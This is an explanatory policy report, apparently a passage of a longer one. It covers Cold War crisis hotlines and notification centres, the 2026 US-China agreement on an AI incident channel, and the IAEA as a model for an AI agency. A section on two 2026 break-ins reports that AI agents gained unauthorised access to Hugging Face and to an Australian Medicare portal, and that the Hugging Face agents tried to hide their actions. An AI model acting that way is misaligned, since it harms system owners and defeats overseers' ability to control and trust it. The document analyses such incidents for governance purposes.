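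The centres handled about 1,800 messages in their first year and 15,000 notifications in 1997. Traffic grew mostly because the number of agreements they served rose from two to nearly 20. It continued after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Russia suspended New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in February 2023, but both sides said they would keep announcing missile launches. A Russian commander confirmed in December 2024 that they still did (Kelly 2024, Reuters).

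Since 2013 the centres have also carried notices about cyber incidents, the closest existing equivalent of notices about AI. Gottemoeller and Zhukov's data for the American centre show nearly 12,900 New START messages between 2017 and 2022 but only 26 cyber messages. New START obliged each side to report on missiles and bombers that the other could count. A government has far more freedom to decide whether to report a computer intrusion, and it may have caused the intrusion itself. An AI incident channel without firm reporting duties could easily carry as few messages as the cyber one.

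### What the channels can take credit for

Nobody can show that these arrangements prevented a nuclear war, because there is no way to know how the Cold War would have gone without them. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence of cause and effect, though they believe the centres have reduced the risk of miscalculation. (Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, so she is not a neutral source.) They also say that the number of messages does not measure safety. The messages show that the line works and that people on both sides are used to it.

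Two episodes better show what a good channel can do. On 11 September 2001 the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link with Moscow just as American forces were going on higher alert. The State Department's centre sent a short message saying that the alert "is not directed at Russia". Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush, and he offered help. Putin might have done the same without the message, but it removed an obvious chance of misunderstanding.

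In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a weather rocket, but the notice never reached the crews watching for missiles. Russian forces went on high alert, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. This seems likely, although it is a judgement about something that did not happen.

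Channels are much less useful against deliberate harm. According to Russia Matters, President Barack Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn Putin against disrupting the American election by hacking, though in other accounts the message went through the Risk Reduction Centers. Such a warning is a threat, and its effect depends on whether the recipient believes it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the centres offered no way to deal with Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine, because they were not designed for that.

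### The calls that China did not take

The United States has had a harder time reaching China. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials later complained that their Chinese counterparts had not taken their calls in the first hours. Beijing blamed the American plane for the collision and demanded an apology. The two defence ministries already had a forum under a January 1998 agreement to consult on maritime safety, but they had intended it for regular meetings, not emergencies.

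China's military again declined to talk in February 2023, refusing a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian craft that had blown off course. China's defence ministry said that the Americans, by using force, had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. The American view is that the two militaries most need to talk at tense moments.

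*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) collects several explanations that researchers offered at the time. One is that the Chinese military regards transparency as a disadvantage and thinks that crisis lines make increasingly bold behaviour seem normal. This view has some logic, because if a phone call can defuse every close encounter near China's coast, American planes can keep flying there at less risk. Another explanation is that answering could hurt an officer's career, since he may have to take bad news to his superiors and may be blamed for it.

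The two explanations suggest different remedies. Better equipment would not persuade a government that thinks a hotline helps its rival. But if officers are afraid to answer, standing orders might help, because an officer instructed to receive a certain kind of message takes no personal risk by doing so. Gottemoeller and Zhukov recommend something similar for the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with formats agreed beforehand so that officials need not ask permission for each notice. They expect this to be difficult for China, where superiors oversee such communications closely. They also quote a Chinese paper of August 2023 that puts crisis prevention ahead of crisis control. Routine notices fit that principle better than a hotline does.

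### The proposals for AI

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, was among the first to connect this history with AI. His report *Call me, maybe?* covers hotlines and global catastrophic risk in general. He has also argued that donors should pay more attention to measures that limit the damage once something has gone wrong, and he later applied this reasoning to frontier AI. Most safety work rightly aims at prevention, but prevention can fail, so governments also need ways to respond to an incident and contain it. In June 2024, Ruhl wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about why the existing US-China crisis hotline does not work.

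A report by Shoker and colleagues, based on a workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, covers a broader range of measures. Besides hotlines and incident sharing, the participants proposed published descriptions of what a model can do and where it fails, labels that identify AI-generated content, joint attempts to find a model's weaknesses, crisis exercises, and shared data and evaluations. Companies could carry out many of these without a treaty. The report acknowledges limits, particularly that outsiders often cannot check a published description, and that a rival might have reasons to exaggerate or understate what its models can do.

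The participants could not settle what would count as an incident. The term could cover problems as different as a model that turns out to be able to design a dangerous chemical agent and a disinformation campaign that uses an ordinary model. They also left open why anyone would report honestly, and how to protect trade secrets and users' privacy. They suggested borrowing methods from other industries, which remove identifying details from reports or send them through a trusted third party. Another precedent is the computer emergency response team, whose specialists collect reports of cyberattacks and help victims recover.

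The workshop deliberately left out cyber risks, on the ground that they deserved their own forum. That was reasonable for keeping the meeting manageable, but it leaves a large gap now. A break-in to foreign networks by an AI agent is both an AI incident and a cyber incident, and the victim would get no help if the teams responsible for each left it to the other.

Proposals since 2025 have been more concrete. Bucknall and colleagues favour shared definitions, and *AI Security Priorities* proposes an agreed scope for reports, both of which would partly settle what counts as an incident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests giving notice before large training runs, much as the 1988 launch agreement did for missile launches.

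### From missiles to models

| Cold War arrangement | What an AI channel could copy | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A secure written line to leaders for the gravest cases | Leaders cannot handle frequent technical reports |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | A duty to report unexplained events at once and contain them | A company usually owns the system, and its government may not know |
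| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Rules written by the people who do the work | Ships can see and identify each other, but software agents often cannot |
| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Permanent staff, fixed formats and constant testing | Reading an AI report takes technical skill as well as translation |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Notice of planned training runs or releases | An accident has no planned date |

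The launch agreement works well partly because a missile launch is hard to hide. Each side can detect the other's launches with its warning systems, so it soon discovers a false or missing notice. An AI incident may leave nothing for the other side to detect. An agent could copy data from a foreign laboratory and erase the traces, or a company could discover a dangerous failure during a test and tell nobody. A government then cannot check whether its rival is reporting everything, and has to judge the channel by the incidents it learns of in other ways.

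A missile also belongs to a state, and the officials who order the launch can tell the message centre about it. An AI company would have to tell its government first. Private space launches show how this can work. Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) notes that private organisations now launch rockets too, which adds to the danger that somebody will mistake a launch for an attack. A government that licenses launches knows about them in advance and can pass on the details. The equivalent for AI would be a national law requiring companies to report serious incidents within hours. Without one, governments would have to rely mostly on news reports for the information they shared through an international channel.

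A launch begins at a known moment, whereas an AI incident may go on for days before anyone notices, and its cause may stay unclear for weeks. The 1971 wording suits such incidents because it calls for a report while the event is still unexplained. An AI version could call for a first message that says only what is happening and which networks it affects, with the cause to follow. It could also copy the other side's duty, so that a country that finds a strange intrusion would ask the suspected country of origin about it before deciding that it was an attack.

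The threshold for reporting incidents would need more work. Under the 1971 agreement, the two sides had to report only events that could lead to nuclear war, so there were few of them and little doubt about their importance. An equally high threshold for AI incidents might leave the channel unused for years and its staff out of practice, while one set too low could bury an important warning among hundreds of trivial ones. A sensible compromise is to report minor incidents in a weekly summary and reserve immediate notices for AI agents that are still active outside their operators' control or have reached systems such as power grids.

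Attribution is hard at sea or in space, and much harder in a computer network. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whose work Shoker and colleagues cite, proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous military systems, especially ships and aircraft. Their proposal stays close to the 1972 rules because a drone ship is still a visible object with an owner. A software agent can run on rented machines in a third country, and a criminal or another government can make its work look like somebody else's. Shoker and colleagues warn that a third power might exploit crisis communication between two others. An honest answer to a question about an intrusion will therefore often be "we do not know yet", and the side that asked must be prepared for that answer.

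Both sides also need to be sure who is writing. AI can now imitate a voice or a face in conversation, so a video call from a foreign leader proves less than it used to. The old hotline dealt with a simpler version of this problem by encoding messages with keys delivered through the embassies. A dedicated written link still helps confirm the sender, and it gives experts a text to examine.

Of the five channels, the Risk Reduction Centers have the most to offer as an organisation. They have permanent staff who are used to sending routine messages, and the American centre already handles international cyber incidents (Gamberini, 2024, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*). An AI centre would need different specialists alongside the translators. A launch notice contains three facts that any duty officer can understand, but a warning about a runaway AI agent might contain code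 samples and instructions for blocking it, which are useless until they reach someone who runs a network. Norway's 1995 notice did not reach the right people inside the Russian government, and an AI warning would often have to go beyond government, because many of the people who can act on it work for private companies.

Routine testing might also help with unanswered calls. When technicians exchange test messages every two hours, they find a broken or abandoned line long before a crisis, and answering is part of somebody's job. Beijing could still order its staff to stop, as it refused Austin's call in 2023, but that would interrupt the regular exchange, and Washington would notice within hours.

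## What have the United States and China agreed on AI?

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Each government's account of the summit covers both promises in three sentences. Neither account defines an incident or names an office for reporting one, and it is not established whether the channel was working by early December. The two governments had started an official dialogue on AI once before, in 2024, but it lapsed after one meeting.

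### The first attempt

When President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November 2023, their governments announced a channel for consultation on AI. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that without common aims the two governments might only create "another forum for ritual airing of grievances". Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side.

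The two delegations wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated them much as it had treated earlier talks on climate, partly as a technical discussion and partly as a way to steady the whole relationship. The Americans saw them as a specialised forum for managing risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024) noted that a Chinese statement of August 2024 pointed to a second round. But as of September 2026, the Geneva meeting was still the last official AI dialogue between the two countries, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

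In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society, writing before the 2026 dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. It is narrow, because AI could still help detect an attack or choose targets as long as a person gives the order. Both sides probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. The Geneva channel did not outlast the change of US administration in January 2025. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

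### Starting again in Beijing

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They did so even though Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could hold the talks because it was "in the lead".

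Quartz (2026) reports that Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks and would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In late July the two governments had still not settled the date, place, agenda or delegates. Beijing needed another month to decide which ministries should send officials, and it wanted technical talks rather than political ones.

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit, as part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. The official Chinese report, carried in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, at the end. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI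 incidents that count as national security threats. Attaching AI to the trade talks had the advantage that these officials already met often and reported to their presidents, but it also means that a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the talks on AI.

Neither government came to the September summit in Washington asking for limits on AI. Trump wrote beforehand that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he had dismissed fears of AI ending humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China catch up. It also reports that Chinese officials and state-backed media had called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Xi was more measured at the White House, saying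 that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. An incident channel suited both leaders because it would not restrict either country's AI.

### One agreement, two texts

The White House published the American version late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. Beijing published its own list of results the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces it in full.

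| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |
| Date for opening the channel | None | None |

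The White House says the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably has no practical effect, because the Trump administration uses the term for AI in general. In its usual technical sense, the term covers only machines that do not exist yet. Similar differences in wording could still cause problems for anyone drafting a joint definition of an incident.

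The dates also differ slightly, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. A more important ambiguity is what counts as an exchange. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the meeting Trump and Xi planned for November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. On that reading, a few minutes' conversation between the presidents would be enough. If the phrase means a meeting of specialists, each side has to appoint a delegation and prepare an agenda.

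Both texts commit the two governments only to exchange views and create a channel. Neither government has to send a message when something goes wrong, or answer one, whereas the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents requires immediate notice. The Chinese text separately records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but that passage does not mention AI.

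### What the texts leave out

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to trigger a message, or what each side would tell the other. Under the American proposal to cover threats to national security, each government would decide for itself what qualifies, and could interpret the phrase as broadly or narrowly as it liked.

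The texts also do not specify who would send a message. Bessent worked on the channel in the talks before the summit, but a finance ministry is an odd recipient for an urgent technical report about a runaway AI agent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that the job would probably need dedicated technical staff. He suggested placing them in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The end of the Geneva channel is a good reason to choose permanent officials, who are more likely to keep their posts when an administration changes.

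Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend learning from the maritime safety forum that the two countries' militaries set up in 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something useful from them. The forum was still meeting in 2026, in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). But the two militaries never meant it for emergencies, so an AI version would need a line for urgent communication as well as regular meetings.

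The contents of a message are also undecided. A sender could say only that an agent has escaped, or add technical details that help the other side find and block it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival through periods of tension will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. After the Kratsios memo, American officials may well suspect that a Chinese request for more detail is an attempt to learn how a system works. Chinese officials also have reason for caution, because Washington could cite a candid accident report to argue for tighter controls on chips.

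The recipient would need permission to pass some of the information to the companies that run the affected networks. A rule that kept every message secret would protect the sender but make many warnings useless.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command of the technology.

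The part about testing goes further than the September texts, which mention only risks and benefits in general. It is close to Guterres's request for cooperation on testing and evaluation. But Bessent described only what the American side expected. He said the two governments had agreed to establish the alert channel, which does not suggest it was already open.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination on AI's security risks and for the technology to remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s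 best option to contain chip row* reports that they announced no major breakthrough.

It is unclear whether officials held the promised exchange in November, or who took part if they did. The Chinese account of the summit mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. The leaders did discuss AI, so either government could say their meeting was the exchange. Specialists may also have met privately, as officials often do on sensitive subjects.

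Bessent reported one new understanding the day after the summit, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans need to be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. He first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These rules differ considerably, because a drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first but might comply with the second if a general had ordered the battle.

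No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi's published remark about human control is consistent with the agreement but does not mention the military. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the agreement would work or who would monitor it. The agreement is broader than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker because it rests on one American official's account.

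Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless there are clear limits on which decisions people must make. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike is involved in the decision but may not have time to question it.

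### Two break-ins as a test

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the missing definition matters. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise. They also tried to hide what they had done, VOA reports. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. In June, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September.

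Neither incident was between the United States and China, and the two governments had not yet agreed on a channel. If they had, what American officials had to tell Beijing would have depended on the channel's rules, and three versions have been described. Triolo expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The American proposal in New York would have covered threats to national security. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another American think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

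| Rule for sending a message | Hugging Face, July | Medicare portal, June |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent gains unauthorised access in the United States or China | Yes, from 20 July if OpenAI told the government at once | No, because the portal is Australian |
| The incident threatens national security | Possibly, after officials had assessed it | Probably not, unless Washington counted a threat to an ally |
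| The incident causes serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Probably not |

Of the three rules, only Triolo's would clearly have produced a warning, and that warning would have come a week after the attack ended. American officials could have sent it sooner if the rule had also covered unexplained incidents, as the 1971 agreement does. Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July would then have been enough to trigger it, provided the company's engineers could already see that AI agents were involved. By that date Beijing could have read about the attack in the news. A warning on 20 July could still have usefully named the company whose agents were responsible, so that Chinese platforms could look for signs of the same agents in their own systems.

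The Medicare case would be more worrying if the portal had been in China. Triolo's rule would then have applied from the day the agent got in. But nobody can warn of an intrusion they do not know about. Australia, a close American ally, did not hear about its own until September, and Beijing would probably not have heard sooner. With a delay of two months or more, the choice of rule would have made no difference.

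This supports Triolo's argument that both governments first need domestic systems that require the main AI companies to report serious incidents, and that agreeing on a threshold for telling each other would make sense only after that. Companies may not notice what their agents have done, so a reporting law would also have to make them keep and check records of their agents' activity.

Chan's rule has a different weakness, in that the message would arrive too late to prevent the harm. A hospital that has lost its computers already knows that something is wrong. But the rule would keep trivial messages out of the channel, which is valuable, and the message could still help to prevent retaliation.

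Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Both incidents look like accidents of the kind she describes, but Hugging Face could not have been sure of that while the attack was under way. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to do after a first message than for deciding whether to send one. A government that ordered an attack would not report it, though it might report one by criminals on its territory. Sisson proposes that both leaders be told quickly of any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure, whatever the cause.

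### How much more can the relationship bear?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He argues that cooperation is hard because the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In May, Bessent had drawn a more hopeful conclusion from the American lead.

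Events in November partly support McGuire. Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. After the summit, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

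McGuire's argument is stronger against any agreement to limit AI development than against finishing the incident channel, because narrow contacts can continue during a dispute over technology. The two militaries held talks on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and their maritime talks in Shanghai took place in the same week as the new chip controls.

The greater obstacle may be domestic, because a duty on American companies to report incidents would be a new rule for AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At APEC he called the technology "almost completely good", but added that "we have to watch it". According to Stan, Kratsios wants to keep the dialogue from moving towards global governance, but a national reporting rule would not raise that problem.

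Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests that the two countries start by discussing how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Reporting by companies would fit naturally into that conversation, which would not require either side to reveal an incident. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they name the offices that will run the channel, technicians can begin testing it while lawyers negotiate the definition of an incident.

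## How does the International Atomic Energy Agency work, and what would an AI version do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons. People who propose an AI agency are usually thinking of these checks. However, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers admit inspectors only by choice. An AI agency on the same terms could require inspections in most countries but not in the leading AI states, which are the ones Guterres was addressing.

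### A bargain with inspectors

The agency grew out of President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) describes the American offer as nuclear technology for other countries in exchange for their giving up nuclear weapons. When the agency opened in 1957, its terms were looser than that. A country that received material or equipment through it promised not to use them for any military purpose and let inspectors check, but the promise did not cover anything the country built by itself.

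All members meet once a year, and a Board of Governors from 35 countries makes most decisions between meetings. The outgoing board gives about 13 seats to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, with some allowance for region, and the full membership elects the rest. The leading nuclear countries therefore nearly always have a seat, but none has a veto. An AI agency could sensibly copy this, since it would need the United States and China on its board without letting either block an inspection.

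The IAEA has no general right to enter a country. Its rights come from its agreement with each state:

- **Most countries** have a comprehensive agreement, which puts all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under nuclear safeguards. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms makes clear that this includes material the country has failed to declare.
- **India, Israel and Pakistan**, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept safeguards only on particular plants and materials.
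- **The five recognised nuclear powers** (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) each offer a list of facilities from which the agency may choose.

The UK made such an offer in its own agreement to show other countries that inspection would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, according to the UK government (2018). According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 of the 190 states where the agency applied safeguards in 2024 had comprehensive agreements.

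### What an inspector counts

Nuclear safeguards work rather like a financial audit. The state tells the agency how each plant is designed and keeps an account of the material that enters and leaves it. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should hold 110 kg. Inspectors count the containers, measure some of them and send samples to a laboratory, while cameras and seals help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. If the inspectors find 109.5 kg, they have to decide whether the missing half-kilogram is a measurement error or has been diverted to a weapons programme.

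The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235). The agency also looks for repeated small losses, because 16 losses of half a kilogram of plutonium would add up to a significant quantity. Large plants are the hardest to check. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 0.1% equals a significant quantity.

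How often inspectors need to check nuclear material depends on how fast a state could turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates below assume the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Traditional goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
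| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

An advisory group proposed the first numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Under the goals for metal, a state could finish the parts weeks before the agency expected to notice. The system deters states by threatening to expose them, but it cannot guarantee other governments enough time to stop a state that goes ahead.

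If inspectors find a violation, the director general informs the Board, which can tell the state to correct it and can cut off the state's technical assistance. The Board can also report the state to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. The Council's response depends on politics. It imposed sanctions on Iran after the Board reported it in 2006, but took no action against Syria, which the Board reported in 2011. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that Council politics limit the agency's independence. The veto would limit an AI agency even more, since the United States and China both have one.

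### The larger plan that failed

In March 1946, 11 years before the IAEA was founded, a group of American experts that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed a more ambitious system, which the usual analogy leaves out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives a detailed history of the proposal, which became the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. The experts thought inspection alone would not work, so they wanted a UN authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving power stations and peaceful research to individual countries. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down.

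Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman appointed to represent the United States in the UN talks, made the plan tougher. He presented it on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, before the United States gave up anything comparable. Five days later Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union, proposing that every country first destroy its bombs, within three months, and that the veto stay. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland in effect killed it by abstaining.

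Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival, and each possible order of steps favoured one side. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. A study cited in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American nuclear dominance. China could easily see an American plan for AI inspection the same way, particularly if it began with a survey of Chinese data centres.

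*You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 forum post on lessons for AI, calls the agency created in 1957 "much weaker". At first, the agency mostly checked individual reactors and shipments. Its reach grew with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

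Even then, inspectors mainly looked where a state told them to look. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement, and the agency regularly checked the material Iraq had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at the same site as the declared material. The agency's accounts had balanced because Iraq had not declared the material in the secret programme.

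In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The programme led to the Additional Protocol in 1997, under which a country reports on much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors into places where it has declared no material. Countries can choose whether to accept the protocol, so those that cause the most worry can refuse. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 also had a protocol in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

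Critics such as Watson, in *IAEA AI Model Has Already Failed*, consider this a poor model to copy. That seems too harsh. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, whereas nine have them today. Only North Korea built them after joining the treaty, and inspectors noticed that its plutonium accounts did not add up in 1992, 14 years before its first test. (Alliances and expense also held countries back, so the agency cannot take all the credit.)

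The IAEA's slow development is a better reason for doubt. The agency got its present powers 51 years after Baruch spoke. Zaidi and Dafoe put the world's nuclear weapons at fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. An AI agency that started weak and improved over decades might well become as useful as the IAEA, but probably too late for the period its supporters worry about most.

### Who has asked for an AI agency

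The idea of an international AI agency predates the current AI race. A footnote in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) lists arguments for one by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman from 2021 and by Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel from April 2023. The comparison with the IAEA became prominent a month later, when Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems.

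OpenAI proposed in 2023 that any project above a threshold of capability or compute should be subject to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer released a system. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. The authority would leave weaker systems alone, and it would not decide what an AI is allowed to say. OpenAI considered the risks of the systems then in use comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the proposal would have placed little burden on the company at the time, though the burden would be much greater now.

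Guterres said in June 2023 that he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts the Pope among the other early supporters. Belfield also wants such an agency, but admits that nobody had made a substantive proposal at that point and that critics attacked the idea for that reason.

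Guterres asked an advisory body of experts how AI should be governed, and it published its final report in September 2024. The United Nations (2024) announced seven recommendations and a "distributed architecture" for governing AI, which suggests several linked arrangements rather than one central authority. The recommendations did not include a new agency, but the report discusses the idea separately, in a section on institutional models headed "An international AI agency?". The experts preferred lighter arrangements for the time being. They thought that states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

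That condition is reasonable but hard to apply, because it sets no threshold for seriousness. A supporter of an agency could argue that the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 met the condition. A sceptic could reply that the attack did limited damage and that national authorities could handle the next one.

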